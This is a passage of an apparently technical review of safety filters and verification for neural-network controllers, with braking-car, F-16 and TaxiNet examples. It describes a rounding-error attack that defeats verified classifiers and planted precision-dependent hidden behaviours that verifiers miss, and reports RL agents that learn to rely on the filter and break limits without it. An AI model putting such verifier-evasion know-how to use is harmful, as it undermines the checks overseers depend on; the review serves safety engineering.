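| Random replacement | −0.39 | −0.13 |
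| Fallback replacement | −0.27 | −0.34 |
| Projection | −0.31 | −0.34 |
| Masking | −0.43 | −0.25 |

Every filter improved the reward of the continuous-action policy, which had a violation rate of 0.94 without a filter. The discrete-action policy had no violations in these test episodes even without a filter, and adding one either did not help or reduced its reward. Many of the differences between rules are also within the variation between runs.

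Krasowski and colleagues recommend replacement partly because it is the easiest rule to implement for continuous actions. When they used projection, small numerical errors sometimes left the optimiser without a solution. Projection also tends to put the system at the edge of the safe set, where few safe actions remain for the next step. They still consider projection suitable for an engineer who already has a barrier function or a predictive controller.

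## How runtime safety filters fail, and their record in use

The proof behind a runtime filter assumes that a safe action exists in every control cycle and that the filter finds it in time. If either assumption fails, the machine can crash even with the filter on. Even when both hold, the filter can make the machine useless.

### When no action satisfies the filter

A barrier-function filter solves an optimisation problem to find the permitted action nearest to the proposed one. If no action is permitted, the problem has no solution, but the machine still needs a command.

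Suppose another vehicle is following the braking car so closely that it will hit the car from behind if the car brakes harder than 3 m/s². The engineer adds this limit to the filter as a second constraint, a ≥ −3. The barrier condition with γ = 0.5 is still a ≤ 2.5h/v − 5, where h = d − v²/10. At 40 metres and 20 m/s, h is zero, so the barrier condition requires braking of at least 5 m/s², while the second constraint allows at most 3 m/s².

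The conflict can arise even if the filter has been slowing the car gently since the gap was 80 metres. When the gap is down to 37 metres and the speed is 15.7 m/s, the barrier condition requires braking at slightly more than 3 m/s². If the car then brakes at exactly 3 m/s², it hits the obstacle at about 5 m/s.

The usual remedy is to derive the safe set from the available braking. With h = d − v²/6, the barrier condition becomes a ≤ 1.5h/v − 3, which never requires braking of more than 3 m/s² inside the safe set. The drawback is that the filter starts to brake at 107 metres instead of 80.

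This doesn't help if the follower appears when the car is already at 50 metres and 20 m/s, because no action then satisfies both constraints for long. The engineer has to decide in advance which constraint is less important, and many filters let the optimiser violate that one at a high penalty. Here, braking at 4 m/s² would stop the car just in time, but the follower might hit it from behind.

Actuator limits cause the same failure. Wabersich and colleagues point out that even an ideal filter has no solution from some permitted states, so the system must start and stay in a smaller set. Their pendulum's motor is too weak to hold it at every permitted angle, so a filter based on the angle limit alone would require torques that the motor can't produce. Hamilton-Jacobi methods account for these limits when computing the safe set, and some learned filters are trained to do so.

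### When the system stalls

A very small safe set is easy to find. Hsu and colleagues give the example of all the positions in which a robot stands still without touching anything. The robot can stay in this set forever by not moving, but a filter that uses the set will reject every action that would start the robot moving. In milder cases, a robot in a crowd stops because somebody might step into any path it could take. Roboticists call this the "freezing robot" problem.

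Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, enlarges the set by adding a recovery policy, which brings a moving robot to rest. For a car, this can simply be full braking. For a walking robot, reinforcement learning can train it:

1. Run the main policy for a random length of time and keep the final state, provided it is not already unsafe.
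2. Start the recovery policy from that state, and reward it for reaching a safe resting state.

The filter simulates the recovery policy from each new state before relying on it, so nobody has to prove that the policy always works. If the dynamics are known exactly, as Bastani assumes, a poor recovery policy causes more interventions but not crashes.

### Late answers and short horizons

A filter can reach the correct answer too late to prevent a crash. Suppose the car decides every 0.1 seconds and is travelling at 20 m/s, 41 metres from the obstacle, when the filter starts a check that will reject holding that speed any longer. If the check takes 0.3 seconds and the car holds its speed in the meantime, it starts braking only 35 metres from the obstacle and hits it at about 7 m/s.

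Bastani's check takes time proportional to the number of steps it simulates. He suggests a time limit, which has to fall within the control period, after which the filter treats the proposed action as unsafe and uses the backup. This is safe because the previous cycle's check already showed that the backup works from the current state. If the check often runs out of time, the car will brake unnecessarily.

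Simulating fewer steps saves time, but it is dangerous if the filter checks only for a collision within those steps. For example, a car that starts 31 metres from an obstacle at 20 m/s and brakes fully for two seconds does not collide in that time, but it is still moving at 10 m/s with 1 metre left.

Bastani's filter avoids this mistake because it rejects any action after which the simulated backup doesn't reach a safe resting state within the horizon. Shortening the horizon therefore only makes the filter reject more actions.

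### Switching back and forth

Chattering occurs when the backup quickly restores just enough margin for the filter to accept the controller's next action. Suppose the car's filter uses the safe set d ≥ v²/8 and its backup brakes at 5 m/s². Near the edge of the set at 20 m/s, each 0.1-second cycle of braking adds about half a metre of margin, and holding the speed for one cycle uses up about 2 metres of it. The car therefore brakes fully for roughly four cycles, releases the brakes for one, and repeats.

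The car remains safe in the model, but passengers would find the ride intolerable, and the jolts wear out the brakes. In Wabersich and colleagues' pendulum example, the backup is in control for only 0.01 seconds at a time, so the torque can jump many times a second.

A filter can switch less often by returning control to the learned controller only when the safety margin is well above the level that triggered the backup. This keeps the backup running for longer, whereas Bastani's filter is designed to return control as soon as it is safe. A barrier-function filter avoids this trade-off by changing the action gradually.

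### Machines that cannot stop

Most fallbacks end in a state of rest. Bastani observes that most robots of interest have one, such as standing upright for a walking robot or hovering for a quadcopter. Some of these states are unstable. A pole balanced exactly upright on a cart stays there in theory, but the slightest disturbance topples it, so the fallback also needs a feedback controller to hold it up.

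A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay in the air, so its fallback must end in a motion it can sustain, such as a climb or a holding circle. A car can stop, but it may not be safe at rest, for example in the fast lane of a motorway. The designer then has to specify how long the fallback remains safe and who takes over afterwards.

### The F-16's ground collision avoidance system

The F-16 fighter has carried a filter with this kind of fallback for more than a decade, though it overrides a pilot rather than a learned controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control when the aircraft is about to fly into the ground, typically because the pilot has fainted under high g-forces or become disoriented.

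*Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP* (Skoog, 2009) describes how an automatic ground collision avoidance system works. A computer predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery now, and compares that path with a digital terrain map. It simplifies the map by keeping only the highest point in each band of distance ahead, so the simplified terrain is never lower than the mapped ground. At the last moment when the recovery would still work, the autopilot rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and climbs, then returns control to the pilot. This is essentially model predictive shielding, with a climb rather than a stop as the backup manoeuvre.

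The designers ranked their aims in case they conflicted:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not impede the pilot's mission.
3. Prevent collisions.

Avoiding collisions comes last because pilots may switch off a system that intervenes needlessly, which would then protect nobody. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the system's avoidance of false alarms contributed most to their trust.

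To find out what counts as a false alarm, the developers had pilots fly towards terrain and pull up when they reached their comfort limit. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than intended. The "nuisance budget" is the time between the earliest intervention that pilots accept and the last one that still clears the ground. If drivers of the braking car accepted an intervention one second before the last possible moment, the filter could act at any gap between 60 and 40 metres at 20 m/s, and all its allowances for error would have to fit into those 20 metres.

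The developers kept adjusting this balance after the first tests. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports changes since 2010, including to the trajectory predictions and altitude buffers, that were meant to widen the protection and reduce nuisance activations. An FAA-sponsored study of the system for light aircraft also recommends that regulators limit both unsafe behaviour and the rate of nuisance activations.

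According to Skoog, by 2009 more than 40 pilots had evaluated automatic collision avoidance on a test F-16 over 22 years, with over 2,500 automatic recoveries. The system also saved the test aircraft from a crash in 1995. Even if all those recoveries had succeeded, the 3/n bound would only put the failure rate below about 0.12 per cent in situations like those tested.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 saves and 13 pilots. These counts are strong evidence of benefit, since an unconscious pilot in a dive would otherwise have little chance of surviving. But they leave out nuisance activations and crashes that the system failed to prevent, so they don't give a success rate.

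The laboratory also writes that the system can prevent 98 per cent of fatal crashes in which a working F-16 flies into the ground. Lyons and colleagues are more cautious, saying that the design aimed to prevent up to 98 per cent of historical incidents. Those incidents involved pilots flying without the system, and pilots who count on it to save them might fly more aggressively. Lyons and colleagues warn that a display showing when the system is about to engage could encourage this. The controller trained with *ShieldNN*'s filter similarly came to depend on the filter.

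*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017) reports more reassuring results from interviews with pilots in service, who generally trusted the system to an appropriate degree and kept a healthy scepticism. The Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the system in April 2026, according to Teichmann's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

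### What the F-16 record implies for learned controllers

The F-16 shows that a filter on a fast aircraft can predict a fallback in real time and wait until the last moment to intervene, yet still act early enough. It also shows that the fallback need not end at rest. Since the filter doesn't depend on why the aircraft is diving, these results should carry over to cases where a network mistakenly commands the dive.

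Under its "do no harm" rule, Auto GCAS manoeuvres only if it is reasonably certain not to make matters worse, so the pilot stays in control when its data are unreliable. This is sensible because a trained pilot is usually right. A filter around an unproven network needs the opposite rule, using the backup whenever it can't show that the proposed action is safe. It will therefore intervene more often, and the F-16 record doesn't show how often would be tolerable.

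Pilots also rarely need the filter, because they seldom fly towards the ground by mistake. A network with a systematic fault might do so on every flight and again after every recovery. The Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science (*AGCAS technology saves pilots' lives*) that the pilots in two incidents over Nevada regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped to recover the aircraft. A network's systematic fault would not correct itself in that time.

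Finally, the ground system avoids terrain, which doesn't move. A filter that has to avoid other aircraft must also allow for what they might do, and the ground system's record doesn't show how well a filter can do that.

### Neural networks in flight

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System programme tested neural networks on real aircraft. The networks were meant to adapt to faults during flight. *Neural Network-based Flight Control Systems* (2022) explains that in early flights the model learned on board did not yet influence the controls. A second phase of flights ran from 2006 to 2008. The programme's lesson was that complexity and unpredictable behaviour under unexpected faults could be serious concerns, especially with people on board, and in 2009 NASA started a project on simpler adaptive methods. The flights are evidence of the need for an independent safeguard, but they provide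 little evidence of how well a runtime filter would work, because the programme was about adaptation.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes the plan and hazard analysis for a more direct test, in which two aircraft would fly in formation. A neural network would control the second aircraft, and a filter would keep it from colliding with the leader or leaving a permitted area. A safety pilot would monitor it and could take over at any time.

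The plan includes separate tests of the filter in which a scripted controller replaces the network. This is a good idea because a script can be written to steer towards the leader and force the filter to act, while a well-trained network might never do so. If the network behaves well and the filter never intervenes, the flight provides almost no evidence about whether the filter works.

If the safety pilot takes over early, nobody learns whether the filter would have prevented a collision. The planned flights would take place only in daylight, with two aircraft and reasonable manoeuvres by the leader, and the human pilots would end the test if conditions went outside those foreseen. Success would show that the filter works with a real network, sensors and delays under those conditions, but not that it could replace the safety pilot.

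## What every proof assumes about the real system

An engineer can train a controller with a certificate, verify the finished network and add a runtime filter. If each safeguard failed on one approach in 100, and the failures were independent, all three would fail on only one approach in a million. But the failures are not independent if all three safeguards rely on the same model of the car. If the model assumes a dry road and the road is wet on one approach in 100, all three can fail on that approach. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The safeguards can share assumptions about the machine, its sensors, its computer's arithmetic and the property that matters.

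### When the brakes are weaker than the model

The braking car's safe set assumes the brakes deliver 5 m/s². Suppose they deliver only 4 m/s² on a wet road. At 20 m/s with a gap of 40 metres, the car still meets the condition d ≥ v²/10, so a certificate, a verifier and a filter based on that condition would all accept the state. But the car now needs 50 metres to stop, so even if it brakes fully from this moment, it hits the obstacle at about 8.9 m/s.

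The usual remedy is to model the uncertainty as a disturbance with stated bounds. If braking is assumed to stay between 4 and 5 m/s², the safe set shrinks to d ≥ v²/8, which covers the wet road but not ice.

Wider bounds reduce performance. The car that can see 50 metres in fog may drive at 22 m/s only if the engineer assumes braking of at least 5 m/s². The limit falls to 20 m/s if the assumed minimum is 4 m/s², to 17 m/s for 3 m/s², and to 10 m/s for 1 m/s², which allows for ice. Unless the car can tell road surfaces apart, it has to keep to the lower speed on dry roads too.

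A margin added for another reason can help by accident. The barrier filter with γ = 0.5 brakes early enough to stop the car on the wet road too, although its proof doesn't cover that case. Raising γ to 5 for a quicker approach would remove this protection, and every check against the dry-road model would still pass.

### Testing whether a model conforms

Engineers have to get the bounds from measurements. Ordinary methods fit a model by minimising its average error, but this does not limit how far the real system can depart from the model (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, 2026). A proof about the model carries over to the real system only if the model is conformant, meaning that it includes all the real system's possible behaviour that matters for the property being proved.

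Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021) define a test for reachset conformance in *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*. Engineers run the real system from known starting states with known inputs, record its outputs, and compute the model's reachable set for each run. The model is reachset conformant if every measurement lies inside this set at the time it was taken. If some fall outside, the engineers can widen the model's disturbance bounds until all of them fit, as *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) describes. Liu and colleagues look for the smallest reachable sets that contain all the data.

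Suppose 100 test stops on a dry road give decelerations between 4.8 and 5.2 m/s². Under the narrowest bounds that fit these data, 4.8 and 5.2 m/s², the car needs at most 41.7 metres to stop from 20 m/s. The recordings contain no evidence that the deceleration could be as low as 4 m/s².

Reachset conformance is enough for proving that a system avoids collisions, because such a proof checks each moment separately, but it is not enough for every rule about the order of events. Lützow and colleagues give the example of a resting pendulum that an unknown push moves slightly left or right, and that stays there at the next time step. The reachable set at both times contains both positions, so a recording that jumps from right to left would pass the reachset conformance test, although the model cannot produce it. A rule that depends on earlier events, such as a speed limit that applies after a warning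 light, needs trace conformance, which requires the model to reproduce whole recorded sequences.

In *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, Tang and Althoff (2024) applied conformance testing to two real robots, each with three degrees of freedom, and built models of them for tasks that involve touching objects. The dynamics change abruptly on contact, so the models also have to allow for uncertainty about that change.

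The recordings cover only some of what a machine can do, so the next question is how likely a new run is to fit. Lützow and colleagues prove that the model will cover, on average, at least a fraction

1 − p/(n + 1)

of new runs, where n is the number of recorded runs and p is the number of disturbance sizes that the method adjusts. For their pendulum, p is 5, so 500 recordings give an average of at least 99 per cent. They also prove that, with a confidence above 99.9999 per cent, 500 recordings give a model that covers at least 95 per cent of new runs. Raising that to 98 per cent takes about 1,160 recordings.

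A worst-case proof covers every case that its model of the machine allows, but if the evidence for that model is that it fits 95 per cent of new runs, the guarantee for the real machine is only probabilistic.

The bound also requires the new runs to come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, so a bound based on five hundred stops on dry roads does not cover wet roads. Careless data cleaning can cause the same problem. Liu and colleagues describe earlier work on real robot arms in which no model was consistent with the assumed errors, so the researchers had to widen the error bounds by hand and excluded measurements they considered outliers. That may be reasonable for estimating a robot's mass, but in a safety proof, excluding outliers could remove the stops on wet roads.

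Training and verification cannot reveal an error in a model if they use that model. A runtime monitor can, by comparing the model's predictions with measurements, but it may find the error too late. Gentle braking works equally well on dry and wet roads, so the error stays hidden until the car brakes hard. After half a second of full braking from 20 m/s, the model predicts a speed of 17.5 m/s, but on the wet road the car is still moving at 18 m/s. If it started braking with a gap of 40 metres, the gap is now 30.5 metres and the car needs 40.5 metres to stop.

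### When a camera estimates the state

A proof about the car usually takes the gap and speed as known. Krasowski and colleagues, for example, assume that the learner can observe the full state with bounded precision. A real car has to estimate the gap, perhaps with a neural network that processes camera images.

If the network overestimates the gap by 3 metres, a filter that should brake at 40 metres brakes at 37, and the car hits the obstacle at about 5.5 m/s. If the learned controller uses the same estimate, it makes the same mistake, so neither corrects the other.

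An engineer who knows that the error never exceeds 3 metres can subtract 3 metres from every estimate. This makes the car safe, but when it stops at an original estimate of 3 metres, the true gap may be anything from 0 to 6 metres. The engineer can no longer guarantee that the car stops within 2 metres of the obstacle.

Bounding the error of a camera network is difficult because no equation gives the image that a camera will record in each state. Much of the research on this problem uses TaxiNet, a network that helps to steer an aircraft along a runway. A camera on the right wing takes a picture, and TaxiNet estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and how far its heading is off. A simple controller uses both numbers to set the steering angle. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), which studies a similar system on a Cessna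 taxiing at 5 m/s, the rule is

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

where φ is the steering angle, p is the estimated distance from the centreline and θ is the estimated heading error.

The 2021 paper uses a generative model, a network that produces artificial runway images from the aircraft's state and a few extra numbers that represent everything else affecting the picture. An engineer can join this network to the one that estimates the state to form a single network that takes in a state and outputs an estimate, so ordinary network verifiers can handle it.

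*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) lists the simplifications that earlier work needed to make such verification practical. The earlier researchers reduced 200-by-360-pixel colour images to 8-by-16 greyscale images, or from 216,000 numbers to 128. They also replaced the image generator with a smaller network that imitates it. Besides the aircraft's state, the combined network has only two inputs, which have to represent all variation in light, weather and runway markings. The proof applies to images that the generator can produce, and no proof shows that real images are among them.

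*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) therefore compares its generated images with real images held out from training. It studies TaxiNet's task and an emergency braking system much like the car in this example. A network estimates the distance to the obstacle from a front camera, and a controller trained by reinforcement learning sets the brakes 20 times a second. The controller receives the true speed, so only the distance is uncertain. Even so, the paper describes emergency braking as the benchmark that remains open.

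*NNLander-VeriF* (2022) uses the geometry of a camera, rather than learned images, to calculate what a landing aircraft's network receives at each position. This links state to image precisely, but geometry alone determines only where the runway appears in the image, not how glare or fog would change it.

Perception errors can greatly change how the closed loop behaves. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) computes the states from which a taxiing aircraft will fail, once with perfect knowledge of its position and once with a neural network that estimates its position from camera images. The network adds failures particularly near the edges of the runway, where the aircraft has the least room to recover. In one simulated run with the network, the aircraft leaves the runway.

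A runtime monitor may not detect such an error. If the camera always overestimates the gap by 3 metres, the estimate still shrinks by the right amount in every cycle, so comparing it with the car's speed does not reveal the error. Detecting it requires a second sensor without the same fault, such as a radar.

### When the computer rounds

Most proofs about networks use real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. The computer rounds after each operation. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. In 64-bit arithmetic, it is 1. The order of operations also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 is 1 even in 32-bit arithmetic.

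Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that this can invalidate a verifier's results. They used image classifiers and a verifier that checks whether any small change to an image could alter its class. Their attack has three steps:

1. Darken an image until the verifier can only just confirm that the classification is safe.
2. Find a permitted change that brings the image as close as possible to another class.
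3. Make tiny random changes until rounding errors tip the network into the wrong answer.

They tried this on 64 images with five implementations of each network, and it worked in 82 of the 320 cases. One implementation, which uses a faster method with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the successes. The same weights can therefore be safe in one software library and unsafe in another.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the network in exact arithmetic, from practical soundness, which concerns the network as it runs. They planted hidden behaviours in a network that recognises handwritten digits. A sum like the one above acts as a switch, because its result depends on the computer's precision or the order of the additions. One version was 98.11 per cent accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 per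 cent accurate in 32-bit. Another, running on a graphics processor, was 0.11 per cent accurate when it handled one image at a time and 98.11 per cent accurate when it handled ten.

Szász and colleagues then tested ten configurations of well-known verifiers, including three of β-CROWN, which is related to the tool that won the recent competitions. Every configuration missed at least two of the planted behaviours. They do not offer a sound alternative, and expect that one would need strong assumptions about the computer, such as a fixed order of operations.

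These experiments involve deliberate attacks, and rounding seems to matter much less without them. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested a formally verified verifier that computes exactly. For three ordinary networks, a search found no test image with a false certificate at the usual size of input change. Murray then altered the weights so that large numbers cancel out in exact arithmetic but leave rounding errors in floating-point arithmetic. The search then found 24, 204 and 370 false certificates, although each network lost less than two percentage points of accuracy.

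To account for this, Murray separately calculates how far rounding can move the outputs and requires that much extra margin. This takes milliseconds per image and loses few certificates on most of the networks. Verifying the program code itself, including its rounding, would be more direct, but the tools are not ready. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tried eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code. On average, the tools gave the correct verdict for 11 per cent and a wrong one for 3 per cent.

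All these attacks target classifiers. Ordinary rounding is a minor risk for the braking car. A 32-bit number stores a gap of 40 metres to within about 2 micrometres, so a margin of a few centimetres should be ample for a network with normal weights. The risk is greater if the engineer does not trust whoever supplied the weights.

A runtime filter helps more here than with the other assumptions. It checks the action the network outputs on the car's computer, so it can block an unsafe action whether rounding or a planted switch caused it. The filter has rounding errors too, but they are easy to bound for a short formula like d − v²/10.

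### When the specification omits a hazard

What a proof guarantees depends on the property chosen, as TaxiNet shows. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. In the 2021 verification paper, the properties to be proved were instead that the aircraft never leaves the runway and that the controller guides it towards the centre. An aircraft could satisfy both and still break Boeing's requirement, for example by starting 3 metres off the centreline and returning slowly. None of the three properties covers other aircraft on the runway.

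A filter can also increase a hazard that its specification omits. ShieldNN, for example, increased curb hits, and the researchers found this only because they counted them.

A specification can also cover too short a time. Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy that is robust at every step may still become unsafe over a long run, as small errors add up. The ACAS Xu networks had passed many checks of individual decisions before a closed-loop analysis found collisions.

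Engineers sometimes leave out a hazard on purpose. Krasowski and colleagues note that researchers often weaken the specification to "legal" or "passive" safety, which does not count unavoidable collisions that others cause. A stopped car still meets such a specification if a lorry reverses into it. The weaker specification is sensible because no controller can prevent every collision, but someone who reads only that the car is "provably safe" might expect it to avoid these collisions too.

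Checking the specification again, at any stage, cannot reveal a hazard that the specification omits. A monitor that tests only for d < 0 will report nothing when the car is hit from behind. Engineers have to find such gaps by studying accidents and near misses, and by measuring harms that the specification leaves out.

### Monitoring the assumptions

Someone who favours proofs can reply that unstated assumptions are worse. A clean test record also depends on the road, the sensors and the computer, but it doesn't show which conditions mattered. A proof for the car explicitly assumes that the brakes deliver at least 5 m/s² and that the gap estimate is within 3 metres of the true gap, so engineers know what to monitor.

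*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) applies this idea to TaxiNet. It models the controller and the aircraft, and at first lets the network's estimates take any value, to work out what must be true of them for the whole system to be safe. Engineers can then test the network against that assumption without needing a model of every possible image.

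Jia and Rinard similarly propose that, for arithmetic, sound verifiers specify which implementations their results cover. The assumption about arithmetic is one of the easiest to enforce, because the car's software can check its precision and library version before it starts.

The reply is partly convincing, but a warning is useful only if it comes while a safe action still exists. A car that detects the wet road during an emergency stop is already braking as hard as it can, so its backup controller can do no more. To be safe, the car would have to keep allowing for the 50-metre stopping distance until a recent hard stop had shown that the brakes deliver 5 m/s², which would lower its performance until then.

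The monitor also depends on sensors. If it checks the gap with the same camera the controller uses, a camera error can affect both. Giving the monitor a radar instead removes that shared source of error, but engineers then have to show that rain or a dirty bumper doesn't disable the camera and radar at the same time.

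## Methods that combine the stages

Safeguards that rely on the same model can all fail together, so adding more of them helps less than it seems to. It can be more useful for one stage to provide something another lacks. The controller can train with the same filter that will protect the machine at runtime, a proof can show where the filter is needed, and the filter's interventions can be used as training data. Each of these combinations is hard to reconcile with one of the assumptions behind dividing the methods by stage.

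### Training under a filter

A filter that runs during training keeps the learner safe while it experiments, which constrained training can't do. The filter's guarantee covers every training run, which weakens the premise that training can ensure safety only on average. But the policy may come to depend on the filter, as the controller in ShieldNN did.

Suppose the braking car's policy proposes to hold 20 m/s at a gap of 40 metres. The filter brakes instead, and the car stops safely and earns its reward. An ordinary learner records the proposed action with this outcome, so holding the speed looks like a good decision. The data don't show that the car would have crashed without the filter. The policy may even learn to brake as late as possible, since that saves time and the filter always intervenes.

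*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) measured how often such dependence forms. The researchers trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or to dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. Half the agents used PPO and half used soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that also learns from stored experience of its earlier policies. The researchers trained each set-up with ten random seeds and tested the finished agents with and without a filter.

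The study covered four filters. Two switch to a backup controller, and two make the smallest correction that meets a barrier condition. In each pair, one filter uses a formula for the safe set and the other simulates the backup controller.

In the docking tasks, the spacecraft starts at rest 100 to 150 metres from its target and has to come within 20 metres at less than 0.2 m/s. The filter enforces a speed limit that falls from about 0.4 m/s at 100 metres to 0.24 m/s at 20 metres. The basic reward function rewards the agent for approaching and docking, but not for staying under this limit. In some set-ups, the agent also receives a penalty whenever the filter intervenes.

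The table gives the results for PPO in two dimensions. The last column is the average number of steps over the speed limit, divided by the average length of a run.

| Filter in training | Penalty | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Steps over the limit, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, formula | No | 85% | 83% | 67% |
| Backup, formula | Yes | 88% | 89% | 0.2% |
| Backup, simulated | No | 92% | 34% | 84% |
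| Backup, simulated | Yes | 73% | 46% | 36% |
| Barrier, formula | No | 96% | 23% | 92% |
| Barrier, formula | Yes | 93% | 80% | 39% |
| Barrier, simulated | No | 96% | 19% | 93% |
| Barrier, simulated | Yes | 95% | 77% | 43% |

Hamilton and colleagues recommend the backup filter with a formula because it intervenes only at the last moment, which leaves the agent more room to explore. Agents trained with this filter and without a penalty still docked once it was turned off, but they exceeded the limit in two-thirds of their steps, so they depended on the filter for safety.

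Filtered training doesn't fully explain the drop from 92 to 34 per cent. Agents trained with neither a filter nor a penalty docked in only 20 to 47 per cent of unfiltered runs across four repeats of the same set-up. Neither group had any reason to obey the speed limit. Agents that trained without a filter but were penalised for speeding docked in 68 to 93 per cent of unfiltered runs. Hamilton and colleagues rank this set-up first, and recommend a filter with a penalty if training itself has to be safe. Results varied so much between repeats that a difference of 20 points in the table could be due to chance.

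The penalty for an intervention may have been too small, at 0.001 points per step compared with 1 point for docking. With the simulated backup, an average run had 108 interventions, which lowered the agent's reward by about a tenth of a point. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the penalty's size to future work.

In three dimensions, the same small penalty was enough. Agents trained with the simulated backup docked in 89 per cent of runs with the filter and 92 per cent without it, and almost never broke the limit. The two filters that use a formula gave similar results, but agents trained with the simulated barrier filter never learned to dock. On the much easier pendulum task, PPO agents given ordinary filtered training did not become dependent on the filter, even without a penalty.

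Another apparent remedy is to record the filter's action instead of the one the agent proposed, but PPO agents trained this way docked in at most 3 per cent of runs. Hamilton and colleagues think these agents explored too little. PPO's updates also assume that the current policy chose the recorded actions, which is false whenever the filter has replaced one.

SAC agents rarely docked in any set-up, probably because the reward had been tuned for PPO. The docking results are therefore weak evidence about whether SAC agents become dependent.

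### Designing the policy to use its filter

Dependence matters less if the filter is always on, and some researchers train the policy to make the best use of it. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, do this for a humanoid robot, without a model of its dynamics. Their system has three main parts:

- A safety critic estimates the worst harm that will follow an action if the robot does its best to avoid harm afterwards.
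- A filter network changes the proposed action as little as possible, but pays a penalty if the critic predicts harm.
- A task policy learns by PPO from runs in which the filter is active, and its reward contains no safety term.

The critic learns from a rule much like the Hamilton-Jacobi update:

Q(x, u) = max{ h(x), min over u′ of Q(x′, u′) }

Here h measures harm and is positive in unsafe states, and x′ is the state that follows action u. In practice, the method also discounts the future.

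The filter's training objective still applies when no safe action exists. The filter then moves towards the action with the lowest predicted harm, whereas an ordinary barrier filter would have no solution. For the car at 30 metres and 20 m/s, that action is full braking.

Zhang and colleagues tested FAITH on a simulated Unitree G1 with 29 joints, which had to keep its whole body out of an area representing a person. Falling over did not count as unsafe. In 4,096 walking runs, the robot stayed out of the area 99.95 per cent of the time, compared with 80.37 per cent for a policy without a filter, and kept 97 per cent of that policy's reward. A barrier filter based on a much simpler model of the robot was nearly as good. At one setting, it matched FAITH's reward with about 12 failures, compared with 2 for FAITH.

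In runs that began with a push, FAITH was safe 85.45 per cent of the time and the best barrier filter 84.52 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. FAITH also earned about 30 per cent less reward, because the robot sacrificed its balance to fall away from the person.

Training through the filter mattered more on a standard task in which a simulated car drives in a circle. Without this training, the average reward fell from 19.2 to 9.0 and the safety rate from 100 to 98.4 per cent. A policy trained without the filter doesn't learn how the filter will change its actions, so it plans badly. A new policy trained through the finished filter did almost as well as the original, which suggests developers could replace the policy and keep the filter.

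However, the penalty that is difficult to choose is now in the filter. On a simple task with one position and one velocity, reducing the filter's maximum penalty to a quarter of its original value cut the safety rate from 100 to 0.01 per cent. Zhang and colleagues say that learning errors, discounting and the finite penalty leave the controller without a formal guarantee. They demonstrated it on a real robot but reported no safety statistics for those tests.

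*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) uses a filter with a partial proof. The policy chooses an action and how long to hold it, up to 0.4 seconds, because less frequent decisions save computing and communication. The filter predicts the machine's tilt at the end of that time. If the tilt would be too large, a backup controller takes over and makes its next decision after the shortest permitted interval. The learner loses 100 points for each override, far more than it can earn in one step.

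On a pendulum, a cart balancing a pole and a two-dimensional model of a drone, the policies waited 1.45 to 3.5 times as long between decisions as a classical method did. The filter overrode at most 2 per cent of their decisions on average. Versions without the filter and its penalty chose intervals 21 to 46 per cent shorter. The researchers removed both at once, so it is unclear which of them helped.

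Haroon and colleagues say that their filter rules out violations by construction on these three systems, but they prove only that a Lyapunov function does not increase while the backup controls a linear approximation of the machine. The tilt can still grow for a while as the function falls.

For a drone with 12 state variables, even this proof fails. At the shortest interval, the backup is unstable in the linear model, and a small deviation can grow by 19 per cent with each decision. The trained policy stayed safe in the reported tests without ever triggering the backup, so its results are no evidence that the filter would have worked. A Lagrangian method without an override did equally well.

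The two filter studies also differ on which algorithms work best with a filter. Hamilton and colleagues found that PPO gained more from a filter than SAC did, but PPO did badly on Haroon and colleagues' pendulum, where methods that reuse stored experience succeeded. Reusing experience lets a learner train repeatedly on rare, penalized overrides. The best algorithm probably depends on how the reward is designed.

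### Verifying before the controller runs

A runtime filter can require a lot of computation if it simulates or optimises in every cycle. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes a remedy by Corsi and colleagues called verification-guided shielding, which uses verification in advance to identify the regions that need a shield.

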